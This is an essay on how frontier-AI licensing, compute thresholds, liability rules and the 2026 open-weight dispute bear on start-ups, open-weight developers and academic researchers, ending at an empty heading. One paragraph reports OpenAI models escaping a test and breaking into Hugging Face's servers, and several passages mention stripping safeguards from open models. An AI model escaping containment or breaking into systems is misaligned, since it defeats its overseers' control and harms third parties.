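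Uncertainty about approval can keep a firm out even if the regulator never refuses anyone. Suppose a developer would spend $19 million on a training run and expects to earn $25 million from the model if it is approved. If it thinks it has a 70 percent chance of approval, the expected income falls to $17.5 million, and a sensible investor would decline. An incumbent that has been through five reviews can estimate its odds far better than a newcomer can. Mark and Scher's proposal to require approval before training as well would at least mean that some refusals came before the developer had spent the money.

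Official discretion makes all of this worse for newcomers. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) recommend that regulators begin with broad principles, such as that frontier systems should be safe, and write specific rules as they learn more. They acknowledge that this gives developers less certainty, and they list among their assumptions that frontier developers can handle it. That assumption is safe for Google but probably not for a firm of twenty people, and they say a more rule-based approach might be preferable if someone contests their assumptions.

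Stigler's example of the Civil Aeronautics Board is the clearest older case in which the effect of licensing on entry can be counted. The board admitted no new trunk airline for more than thirty years. An applicant had to persuade it that the public needed the new service, and existing airlines could object. Congress ended the board's control over entry in 1978, and new airlines began flying within a few years. Throughout, every airline also needed a safety certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration, and it still does.

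Nobody knows how many airlines would have started without the board, so the comparison is limited. Still, it suggests that the danger to newcomers came from what officials asked them to prove. An airline can meet a published safety standard by spending money and taking care, but being careful doesn't prove that a market needs another competitor. An AI licence would be closer to the safety certificate if it really worked like the driving test Brad Smith compared it to.

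Some proposals would let the government block a model without requiring developers to get a licence. Under FRONTIER's July text, a developer could release a model unless the Commerce Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, and the government would have to justify the order at a hearing. A small firm would much rather have that burden of proof on the government. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that Anthropic's leaked October draft went further and would have required the government to win a court order before blocking a model. Safety advocates attacked the draft for this requirement.

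### Costs that arrive indirectly

New York's law applies to companies that train frontier models. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) distinguishes them from companies that only use, host or build on other people's models. The law may still burden this second group through their contracts with developers. A developer that must report a loss of control will often learn about it only from a customer, so it has a reason to require customers to report incidents, keep records and give auditors access. A start-up that buys from four developers could face four sets of obligations, with little power to negotiate them.

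Rules about modified models can also cover firms that never trained a large model. FRONTIER adds the computation used in any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model) to that of the original training run. If someone else trained a base model with 9.95 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a start-up added 1 percent, the total would be just over 10²⁶, and a cautious lawyer might advise the start-up that it had become a frontier developer. Kumar and Manning noted in 2025 that European rules might also reach companies that modify models. The Commission's guidelines that July eased this concern by treating a company as a new provider only if its changes use more than about a third of the original computation.

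SB 1047 would also have imposed costs on small cloud companies. According to an earlier California Assembly analysis, the bill required operators of computing clusters to check who their customers were and to be able to shut down the resources anyone was using to train an advanced model. A giant cloud company can spread the cost of these controls over thousands of customers.

Complying with several states' laws at once can also add costs. According to JD Supra, the first version of New York's RAISE Act defined a "large" developer as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. A company with $80 million in revenue and $150 million in such spending would have owed New York's full duties but only California's basic ones. The amendment removed that conflict. As long as states use the same tests, complying with a second law costs little more than complying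 with the first, and a firm that trains below 10²⁶ FLOP has no duties under either.

The copying may not last. FRONTIER's July text would have stopped states from adding their own duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports. None of the three bills that Hashim and colleagues compare would now displace stronger state laws, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the proposed SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". If several states add different rules, a mid-sized developer will need lawyers in each of them. Firms just above $500 million should worry most, because the smallest ones will mostly stay exempt.

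### What data would settle the dispute

The first data to collect are covered developers' staff hours, audit fees and legal bills, by firm size. FRONTIER would create a public register of large developers, and a regulator could ask each one for these figures when it registers. A sample of firms below the threshold would reveal whether duties are reaching them through contracts, which a list of covered companies can't show.

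Developers' behaviour near a threshold would be better evidence than their complaints. If crossing 10²⁵ FLOP is expensive, some developers will stop just short of it, leaving a cluster of models slightly below the threshold and a gap slightly above. The public data are too coarse to check this. Epoch AI has identified 33 disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP, but where a developer reports no details, Epoch has to estimate the computation from the model's test scores. Developers' confidential records would be precise enough.

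A licensing system would need records of how long each decision takes, how often first-time applicants succeed compared with established ones, and how many applicants give up while waiting. The regulator would have to count these dropouts from its first day, because a company that runs out of money before a decision has no reason to send in another form.

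## Liability and the developers of open-weight models

Liability is a particular worry for open-weight developers because it lasts for as long as anyone uses a copy of the model, whereas a licensing requirement delays the model only before release. A closed provider keeps its model on its own computers and sells access to it, so it can respond to misuse by reading customers' requests, closing accounts, adding a filter or withdrawing the model. An open-weight developer gives up these options once it publishes the weights. It can't recall the copies, monitor their use or stop anyone from training the safeguards away. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites research from May showing that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards quickly and easily.

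Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) describe openness as a choice about each component of an AI system, so a developer can publish some parts and withhold others. Many open-weight developers keep their training data private. For liability, the weights matter most, because the developer loses control of them after publishing them.

A developer's control over its models can also harm customers. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't check every user's nationality in real time. No one else could have switched off a model that customers were running on their own machines. Safety advocates consider this the main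 danger of open weights, but it might be the main reason a customer who had built a product on Fable 5 would want them.

### Who pays under each design

Suppose someone uses a modified model to sabotage a city's water supply and causes $200 million in damage. Four legal designs would treat the companies involved quite differently.

| Design | Closed provider | Large open-weight developer | Small firm that modified the model |
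|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Pays if its testing or monitoring fell short of reasonable care | Pays if a careful company would have tested more or kept the weights private | Pays if it carelessly made the model more dangerous |
| Strict liability | Pays however careful it was | Pays however careful it was, though it could not see the misuse | Pays only if the law covers modifiers, and then probably goes bankrupt |
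| Compulsory insurance | Its insurer pays, and monitoring lowers the premium | Its insurer pays, if any insurer will cover copies that nobody controls | Its insurer pays, but the premium may exceed the firm's income |
| Safe harbour | Pays nothing if it met the listed duties | Pays nothing if the duties end at release; cannot qualify if they include monitoring | Qualifies only if the duties are cheap |

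Negligence is the liability rule most favorable to open release, because a court can weigh the public benefits of publishing a model against the danger. A careful open-weight developer has to take nearly all its precautions before publication, such as trying to strip the model's safeguards and withholding the weights if that proves easy and dangerous. Wu (2026), in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, would go further and exempt non-commercial, fully open-source systems, while acknowledging that open-sourcing may increase misuse. That would help a hobbyist or a university laboratory but probably not Meta. Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, rejects special treatment for open-source AI, comparing it to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that let charities avoid paying for the harm they did.

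Choi seems right about careless developers, since an injury is just as harmful when the model is free. The argument does not extend to strict liability, under which a court does not weigh the model's benefits. Suppose a free model gives its users $100 million in benefits a year, earns its developer $5 million, and causes $20 million in expected harm. Under strict liability the developer would lose $15 million a year and would keep the weights private, even though releasing them would benefit the public overall. A closed provider could raise its prices to cover the $20 million. A legislature could offset the open developer's loss by subsidising useful releases, but it would have to decide which ones were useful.

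In July, the Future of Life Institute (2026), the nonprofit behind the Pro-Human AI Declaration, published a model bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophic harm from frontier models, so victims would not have to prove that the model had a defect. A developer that released weights would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any later use or derivative model for five years. The full text (Future of Life Institute, 2026) declares the development, training and release of a frontier model an abnormally dangerous activity, and rules out the defence that the model acted autonomously.

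All the frontier developers in the chain would be *jointly and severally* liable, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of them and leave the developers to divide it later. Suppose a frontier developer modifies another's model and is 70 percent responsible for the $200 million loss, but has only $2 million. The original developer would have to pay the other $198 million, despite being only 30 percent responsible. This rule would protect victims much better, but a large open-weight developer would have to worry about the finances of companies it didn't know. According to the bill's summary, these duties apply to frontier developers, so a small firm below that level would mostly be liable for its own negligence under ordinary law.

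The Future of Life Institute (2026) also drafted an alternative based on product liability. Product law usually releases a manufacturer when someone else has substantially altered the product, and the draft defines substantial alteration partly by whether the model's capabilities materially change. If removing safeguards counted as substantial alteration, the original developer might escape liability in the cases that worry safety advocates most, and the small modifier would face the claim alone. Ramakrishnan says open-source release, among other activities, tests the limits of product liability. Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, lists the splitting of liability between companies as a risk of fine-tuning, and thinks EU law has begun to address it through its rule on substantial modifications.

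Gabriel Weil proposes a rule stricter than ordinary strict liability. His 2024 article *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that the prospect of paying for the worst disasters deters no one, because they would bankrupt any company or leave nobody to sue. He would therefore let courts add punitive damages in smaller cases, where the company can still pay, if its conduct also risked something far worse. If an accident did $50 million of damage, and the conduct behind it had carried a one-in-ten-thousand chance of killing a million people, that risk would equal a hundred expected deaths. At $10 million a life, the court could add up to $1 billion. A leading closed company could survive that, but most open-weight developers and their customers could not.

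Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer can ask a closed provider for its logs and make it shut down a misused model, but it can't ask anything similar of an open-weight developer after release, so it might charge a very high premium or refuse coverage. The United States has required nuclear plant operators to carry insurance since 1957, but Congress also capped their liability because otherwise private companies might not have built the plants. A cap would help open-weight developers in the same way, but victims of the largest accidents would recover less.

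Safe harbours protect developers that meet listed conditions, so the choice of conditions determines who benefits. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would have shielded developers from some lawsuits over tools for professionals if they published documentation about their models, which open-weight developers can do as easily as closed ones. But if the conditions included monitoring users or cutting off those who misuse the model, only closed providers could qualify, even if the statute never mentioned open weights.

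### SB 1047 before and after the amendments

Two definitions in California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, could have discouraged developers from releasing open-weight models. As introduced in February 2024, the bill counted any modified copy of a model as a derivative, however heavily it had been changed. It also required developers to be able to shut down a covered model along with its copies and derivatives. On a broad reading, Meta would have had to be able to switch off files on strangers' computers. It couldn't do that, so its only safe course would have been to keep the weights private.

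Later amendments narrowed both terms. In the final bill, the shutdown duty covered training and the models and derivatives that the developer itself controlled, so it didn't apply to copies already published. A modified model became a new model with a new responsible developer if the modifier used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $10 million doing so. Otherwise, the original developer still had to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. If a violation caused harm, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

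These amendments protected small companies that modify models by leaving responsibility with the original developer. A start-up that spent $200,000 removing a model's refusals had no duties under the bill, while the company that published the model had to show that it had taken reasonable care to guard against such changes. A company with the resources to train a frontier model is better placed to test for them than a start-up is. But the arrangement may not help the start-up much if the original developer responds by not publishing its models.

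### If a release cannot be undone

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control* proposes that model developers answer for training and release, product builders for what they connect a model to, and users for deliberate misuse. Publication is the last choice an open-weight developer controls, and if it turns out to be a mistake, neither the developer nor a government can correct it. Safety advocates can argue that anyone who takes an irreversible risk with other people's safety should bear the cost. If a small firm can't afford the insurance, it shouldn't take the risk, just as a demolition company that can't insure itself shouldn't use dynamite. Liability would then exclude some firms, but it would exclude them for a good reason.

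That argument is strong if the release adds to the danger, but much weaker if the danger already existed. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging a release by its *marginal risk*, meaning how much it adds to what people can already do with existing tools, including closed models and search engines. The paper found that research on misuse was not good enough to show how much open models added. Courts ask a similar question, since a claimant normally has to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act.

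The test's weakness is that each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten companies publish models in turn, and each model raises the yearly chance of a disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, the chance rises by a full point, even though every company can truthfully say that it added very little.

The final version of SB 1047 did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from public sources other than covered models and their derivatives. A developer could not have excused itself by pointing to a rival's frontier model. A newcomer whose model merely matched one that anybody could already download might therefore have had to pay for harm that would have happened anyway. Excluding harm that people could already cause with downloadable models would be fairer to the newcomer, but the least careful developer would then set the baseline for everyone.

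Recent evidence supports both sides. Uren reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure. The institute compared Chinese models from mid-April with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. With so short a gap, an open release adds little to what paying customers can already do. But those customers work under filters and monitoring, and anyone can remove such safeguards from a comparable open model a few months later. Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, predicts that this gap will shape much of the policy debate. The gap also gives defenders a few months to repair the flaws that closed models find.

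The July incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face's servers is useful to both sides of the debate over open-weight models. OpenAI had turned off the models' safeguards for the test. Uren expects open-weight models to be able to hack like this before long, and then anybody could do the same. But when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with closed models, their safeguards got in the way because the providers couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually take days.

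One good result in computer security is weak evidence about biology. In a post on Anthropic's website, Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while vaccines and other defences would take years. If he is right, a rule could sensibly allow open models that are good at finding software flaws and be much stricter about those that can help with pathogens.

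### The dispute of July 2026

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish the model's weights on 27 July. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked the model third in the world. American companies were already using Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap.

On 20 July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the US government might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Officials considered several ways of doing so in 2025 but dropped them all. One was to put Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties that American firms may not supply without a licence. Another would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach. This would have moved liability from Chinese developers,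 whom American courts could hardly reach, to the cloud companies serving their models. Even without a ban, many hosts would probably have stopped offering Chinese models.

A source close to the administration, who named no company, told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies had approached it every three to five months with an idea for banning open-source models. But the Council on Foreign Relations said that nobody in Washington was pushing to ban open-weight models as such and that the concern was with Chinese ones. Both accounts could be true, but a start-up that depends on a Chinese model would lose it under either kind of ban.

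Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works on strategy at OpenAI, responded within days of the announcement. He claimed that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they discourage investment in frontier AI. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) disputes this. Ball also predicted that the administration might create vague "regulatory risk" around Chinese models instead of banning them. Official warnings could be enough to do this. If a security agency advised against a Chinese model, a bank's lawyers would not need a statute to drop it. Stout calls the approach protectionism without the usual burden of proving harm to an industry.

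Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said on 22 July that Moonshot had built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model on an industrial scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then warned that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. Stout doubts that these tools would restrict access to the weights. An Entity List designation restricts what Americans export to the listed company but does not stop them from downloading a free file. An emergency order against the file itself would run into a legal exemption for informational materials, which helped block parts of the 2020 TikTok restrictions.

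The same day, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI told Axios that it favoured access within a national framework but did not explain how that would work.

The open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared on 24 July, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted it in his first post on X. The signatories acknowledged that a developer loses control of released weights, but argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a few closed models would be single points of failure. They asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" and to address unlawful distillation through narrower laws.

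Accounts differ on who signed and when. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) preserves a copy with 25 names, including Microsoft, Meta and Mistral but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) counted 32 signatories that same Friday, including OpenAI, while Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google both signed at the weekend. OpenAI probably joined within hours and Google a little later. The fullest list, on Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had more than 270 names by 3 August, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Cohere and SpaceX but not Anthropic.

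Amodei replied on Monday 27 July that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that a ban on their use by American businesses would do little against criminals and would protect US companies from competition, which had never been his goal. He instead wanted tighter controls on chips going to authoritarian governments, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He agreed with much of the letter but disputed its claims that openness makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers.

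Mike Masnick of Techdirt was unpersuaded. His headline, *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, continues, "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good" (Masnick, 2026). *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) points out that in June, when Washington pulled Anthropic's own model, the company argued much the same case as the letter. Amodei's narrow claim holds up, because the public reports contain no call by Anthropic for a ban. But a crackdown on distillation could still remove cheap models from the market, which would benefit Anthropic as a ban would.

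No ban followed. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had put none of the companies on the Entity List over distillation. Anthropic had meanwhile tightened its own service, and said this cut the reasoning text distillers could extract by 90 to 99 percent. Stout had recommended this kind of measure in July, arguing that the company selling access is best placed to catch the abuse.

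Congress turned to government purchasing. A House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would bar federal agencies from buying software built on restricted Chinese models. A section of the Senate's defence bill would have the Pentagon prohibit a list of Chinese models and anything substantially derived from them. Neither had become law by then. Because these bills restrict models by origin, an American start-up that had adapted a small, harmless Chinese model could lose its federal customers. Protecting government secrets may justify some of these restrictions, but that purpose is unrelated to preventing pandemics or runaway AI.

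### When equal duties stop open release

Few people in this dispute now defend a ban on open weights as such. The more common proposal is a rule that treats open and closed models alike. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* would make market access for every model depend on passing tests for cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control. The law firm Mishcon de Reya recommends regulating capability, risk and enforceable controls instead of openness alone. These are sensible principles, but a developer loses enforceable controls over a model when it publishes the weights.

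If testers examine a model as the developer ships it, an open model with good refusals will pass, even though somebody can remove the refusals the next day. Testers get a realistic picture of an open model if they first spend a few thousand dollars trying to strip its safeguards. A closed provider can block most such attempts, so it could pass the same test with a more dangerous model. Testing this way would therefore limit how capable an open model may be in the tested areas, but would set no such limit for closed models.

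Duties that continue after release have the same effect. Axios reports that Anthropic backed a Massachusetts bill requiring independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months. A closed provider that failed the second test could fix or withdraw its model, but an open-weight developer could only announce the failure. A government power to block releases burdens open-weight developers less, since it ends at publication, and a developer that received an order could still sell access to the model from its own servers. But it would then be a closed provider, and a customer like Hugging Face, which needed to keep its data on its own machines, could not run the model there.

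Better safeguards could change this. Amodei mentions research by AE Studio and Anthropic on modular training, which may make open models safer. The 2025 paper *Deep Ignorance* tried leaving dangerous biology out of the training data. The resulting models resisted 10,000 steps of training on biological threat material, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood, though they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. Filtering suits knowledge that few people need, but it seems unlikely to work for hacking, because a model that writes good software has most of the skills for breaking it.

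The neutral rule changes little for models below the ceiling, as long as lawmakers keep the exemptions. Amodei approves of proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. But if closed models keep improving and the ceiling stays where it is, open-weight developers will compete with steadily older technology, and fewer exempt models may be worth using. Safety advocates would accept this to limit the risk from pathogens, and might reasonably accept it for autonomous hacking. The case for the ceiling would be much weaker if it also restricted models mainly because they were cheap.

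### Who gains from open weights

Many defenders of open weights are dominant companies in chips and cloud services. Nvidia, AMD and Intel signed the letter, and so did Microsoft, Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and Dell. Free models still need computers to run on, and customers spend more on chips and data centres when models are cheap, so these companies gain from giving away something that others are trying to sell. Zhou reports that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models that also signed. In Yandle's terms, Huang is the bootlegger, while Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation supply the moral case.

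The signatures of OpenAI and Google are weaker evidence than they seem, because signing commits a company to nothing. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman stopped short of directly opposing a ban when journalists pressed him the day before the letter came out. Signing also had little downside for the two companies, while being absent would have been awkward. Whether they publish the weights of anything close to their best models would be more informative.

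In September, Jake Gold, an infrastructure engineer, proposed the reverse of every rule discussed so far. In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) asked Amodei to support a law requiring open weights for any model a company offers to the public. Gold argues that rules written with the leading companies' help will end up protecting them, whereas this one would leave nothing to evade. The law would probably slow frontier development, since companies would struggle to recover billions of dollars from a model that anyone could copy. But it would also make every dangerous release irreversible, so it would solve the problem of capture by giving up the main safeguard that closed models have.

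### What would settle the dispute

The most useful measurement would compare models after testers have tried to strip their safeguards. Testers could spend a fixed sum attacking each new open-weight model, then see whether it helps with pathogens or cyberattacks more than the best model already available for download. A large and repeated difference would support holding developers liable. If the difference were negligible, strict liability would mostly punish developers for harm that would have happened without them. Testers should also compare each new model with the best one available on a fixed date, such as January 2026, because the first comparison would miss a slow rise in the baseline.

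Real attacks would be better evidence than tests, but harder to collect. Security firms that investigate break-ins could record which model the attackers used, when they can tell, and how often defenders used an open model to respond. The record would be biased because closed providers keep logs, while a model run on a criminal's own computer leaves none.

Before making insurance compulsory, legislators could also ask insurers for quotes on two versions of the same model, one closed and one with published weights. A price difference of 20 percent would mean that open-weight developers could afford to comply, while a refusal to quote would mean that the rule would in practice ban open-weight models. If a government starts testing models before release, it should publish the results for open and closed models separately. If only open models fail, that would be a reason to examine the test closely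 and to check whether the failed models can do anything that freely available models can't already do.

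## What university and independent researchers lose

Compute thresholds seldom apply to universities directly, because no university department spends as much as a training run covered by the California or New York law would cost. But most academics study models that others trained, so they can lose what they study if a company or government withholds a model, or if a company's terms forbid testing it.

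### Exemptions for research

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to most research on a model before it goes on the market. The exemption depends on the purpose of the work, so universities, nonprofits and company laboratories can all use it. If a university and a company build a model together and the company then sells it in Europe, the company takes on a developer's duties.

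The rules on publishing a model's weights are less clear. The Act covers models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. A university that posts a model for other scientists can argue that it isn't acting commercially, but the argument is weaker if a company paid for the training and plans to use the result. If the university loses the argument, a free and open licence still exempts it from most of the paperwork, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk. Even with that licence, it would need a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data.

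New York's exemption depends on the type of institution. The RAISE Act that legislators sent to the governor in June 2025 exempted accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education Act*. Anyone who received all rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, became the "large developer" and took on the duties, so a company couldn't avoid the law by having a university train a model and then buying it outright.

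That clause left out two more common arrangements, licensing a model to a company and publishing weights under an open licence, in which the university usually keeps some rights. In both cases, the university would have had to show it was still doing academic research, which is easier for a free release than for a paid licence.

Later versions kept the university exemption, and MoFo notes that the amended act also exempts Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities that share a computing centre. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that the final version no longer covers distilled models. That could help a university spin-off whose small model was trained to imitate a large one.

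California's SB 53 has no university exemption, and its revenue test doesn't protect the biggest universities. Many of them, especially those that run hospitals, take in far more than $500 million a year. Both states also count the computation used in the original training run when someone modifies a model. On a cautious reading, a laboratory that fine-tuned a very large open-weight model could become a large frontier developer in California after a few days' work. A regulator might well reject that reading, but a university's lawyers would probably want the question settled before the project started.

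Some universities opposed the New York bill despite their exemption. *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged* (Field, 2025) reports that a group of technology companies and academic institutions spent between $17,000 and $25,000 on advertisements against it, which may have reached more than two million people. Not every university in the group necessarily approved the campaign, but a university that relies on companies' open models has a reason to worry about rules that don't apply to it.

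### The gap in computing

Universities would have far less computing power than the companies even if no government had regulated AI. In 2024 Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*. Most had between one and eight graphics processors for days or weeks at a time, and 85 percent had no budget for renting more from cloud companies. The sample is small, and researchers short of computing may have been more likely to answer, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. At 3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, eight chips would need about 130 years to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

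The main American response is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. It gives researchers computing, data and models from government agencies and from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to Government Executive (2026), and NSF is now making it permanent. In September NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, to run it.

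Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, reports that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with resources in its first two and a half years. NSF counts more than 800 research projects and over 25 private partners. These figures don't show how much computing each team received, since a team that got a week on a few chips counts the same as one that got a month on a thousand. Under NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), the new award will pay for operations and coordination but not chips. The computing still has to come from other public budgets and from companies, some of which sell the models that academics want to test.

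CalCompute, the public computing cluster first planned in California's SB 1047, has delivered much less. SB 53 revived the plan and calls for a consortium to design the cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027 on its cost, funding, management and users. But according to the California Legislature's analysis, the consortium will be formed only "upon appropriation", meaning once legislators provide money. The UC CalCompute Coalition, a campaign group, was still asking for that money in the spring of 2026. In August, the state's official register entry, *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed no report filed. A private group has asked for donations to write one itself, through Manifund's *CalCompute Framework Report Research Funding*.

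CalCompute has not compensated anyone yet. SB 53's duties took effect in January 2026, but its benefit to outsiders still depended on a later budget. Alaska's Bering Sea villages, by contrast, received their share of the fish at the start.

Even a fully funded CalCompute would address only academics' shortage of computing power, which SB 53 did not cause. They could use it to train modest models or run open ones, but not to study closed models, because they can't run a model there without its weights. If a future law did restrict the release of models, supervised access to those models would come closer to compensating researchers than free computing power would.

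### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic cut researchers off from a leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, by deciding on safety grounds not to sell it to the public. The company had found that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), it gave access to 11 named partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, so that they could repair their software before other companies built similar models. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million in cash to open-source security groups.

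None of the named partners was a university. Anthropic chose organisations responsible for important software, and it made this criterion more explicit in June, when it added about 150 more. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any of these additions could be catastrophic, and for most it could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet security requirements. The criterion is a sensible way to choose who should repair software first. But professors who study how AI models find flaws don't maintain such software, so it excluded most of the people who could have checked Anthropic's claims about the model.

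Simon Willison, an independent developer, thought the software industry might need to invest heavily to prepare for such models, but called the restriction bad news for "those of us who are not trusted partners". Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). OpenAI was also vetting security researchers for a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails. Lobbying favours organisations that know somebody at the company, although neither company's stated criteria mention connections.

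Anthropic has since widened access a good deal. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class that blocks some security and biology requests. Days later, an export order led Anthropic to switch it off. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, which would have included foreign doctoral students. Since 6 October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has let verified users apply for one of three tiers of access to its strongest models, including Mythos.

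Individuals, such as independent researchers and bug hunters, can get only the lowest tier. They show a government identity document, describe their work and should hear back within about two days. The tier covers analysing malware and checking whether a flaw is real, but not writing tools that exploit it. Universities can apply as organisations for the higher tiers, but the listed routes into the middle tier describe in-house security teams, professional testing firms and government teams, and an academic laboratory doesn't clearly fit any of these. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier with the US government. Most members must also let the company keep their data.

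An independent researcher therefore waited about six months for a limited version of what the first partners had in April. That seems a small loss if the delay prevented serious attacks, since in June Anthropic expected rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. The loss would matter more if every new model started with a closed period, because independent findings would always arrive after the company and its partners had formed their view of it.

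### The volunteers who maintain the software

Much of the internet runs on software that volunteers maintain. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), he wrote that the Linux Foundation offered him access to the AI model Mythos and he signed the contract, but weeks passed and nothing happened. Somebody else eventually ran the model on curl's code and sent him the report. Of its five findings, one was a low-severity security flaw, one was an ordinary bug, and three were false alarms, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*.

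Stenberg lost little by waiting, because other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Projects that had received less attention probably had more to gain. According to a May progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical. About 91 percent were real flaws, and 62 percent were confirmed as high or critical.

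These volunteers didn't need access to benefit, since Anthropic searched their code for free, but someone still had to fix the flaws it found. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic estimated it had reported, and some had asked it to slow down. Some of the delay was normal, as the usual 90-day repair period had barely begun. In Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation said that some projects were getting hundreds of reports at once, where a popular project used to get two or three a week. If each report takes two to eight hours, a hundred would take one person 5 to 20 weeks of full-time work.

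In November, an Anthropic scanning service that curl had joined sent the project 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single message. The developers judged that five were vulnerabilities, all minor, and 36 were ordinary bugs, Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner*. But Anthropic's scanner also helped find one of the worst flaws in curl for a long time. Stenberg says that AI reports are now mostly accurate, but that there are so many that the project's main developers are close to their limit.

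Anthropic's help to open-source projects consists mainly of credits for its own product. Besides the $4 million in cash, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers. These credits can pay for a model to write a patch, but not for the time a volunteer must still spend deciding whether the patch is right.

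### The answers that Fable 5 held back

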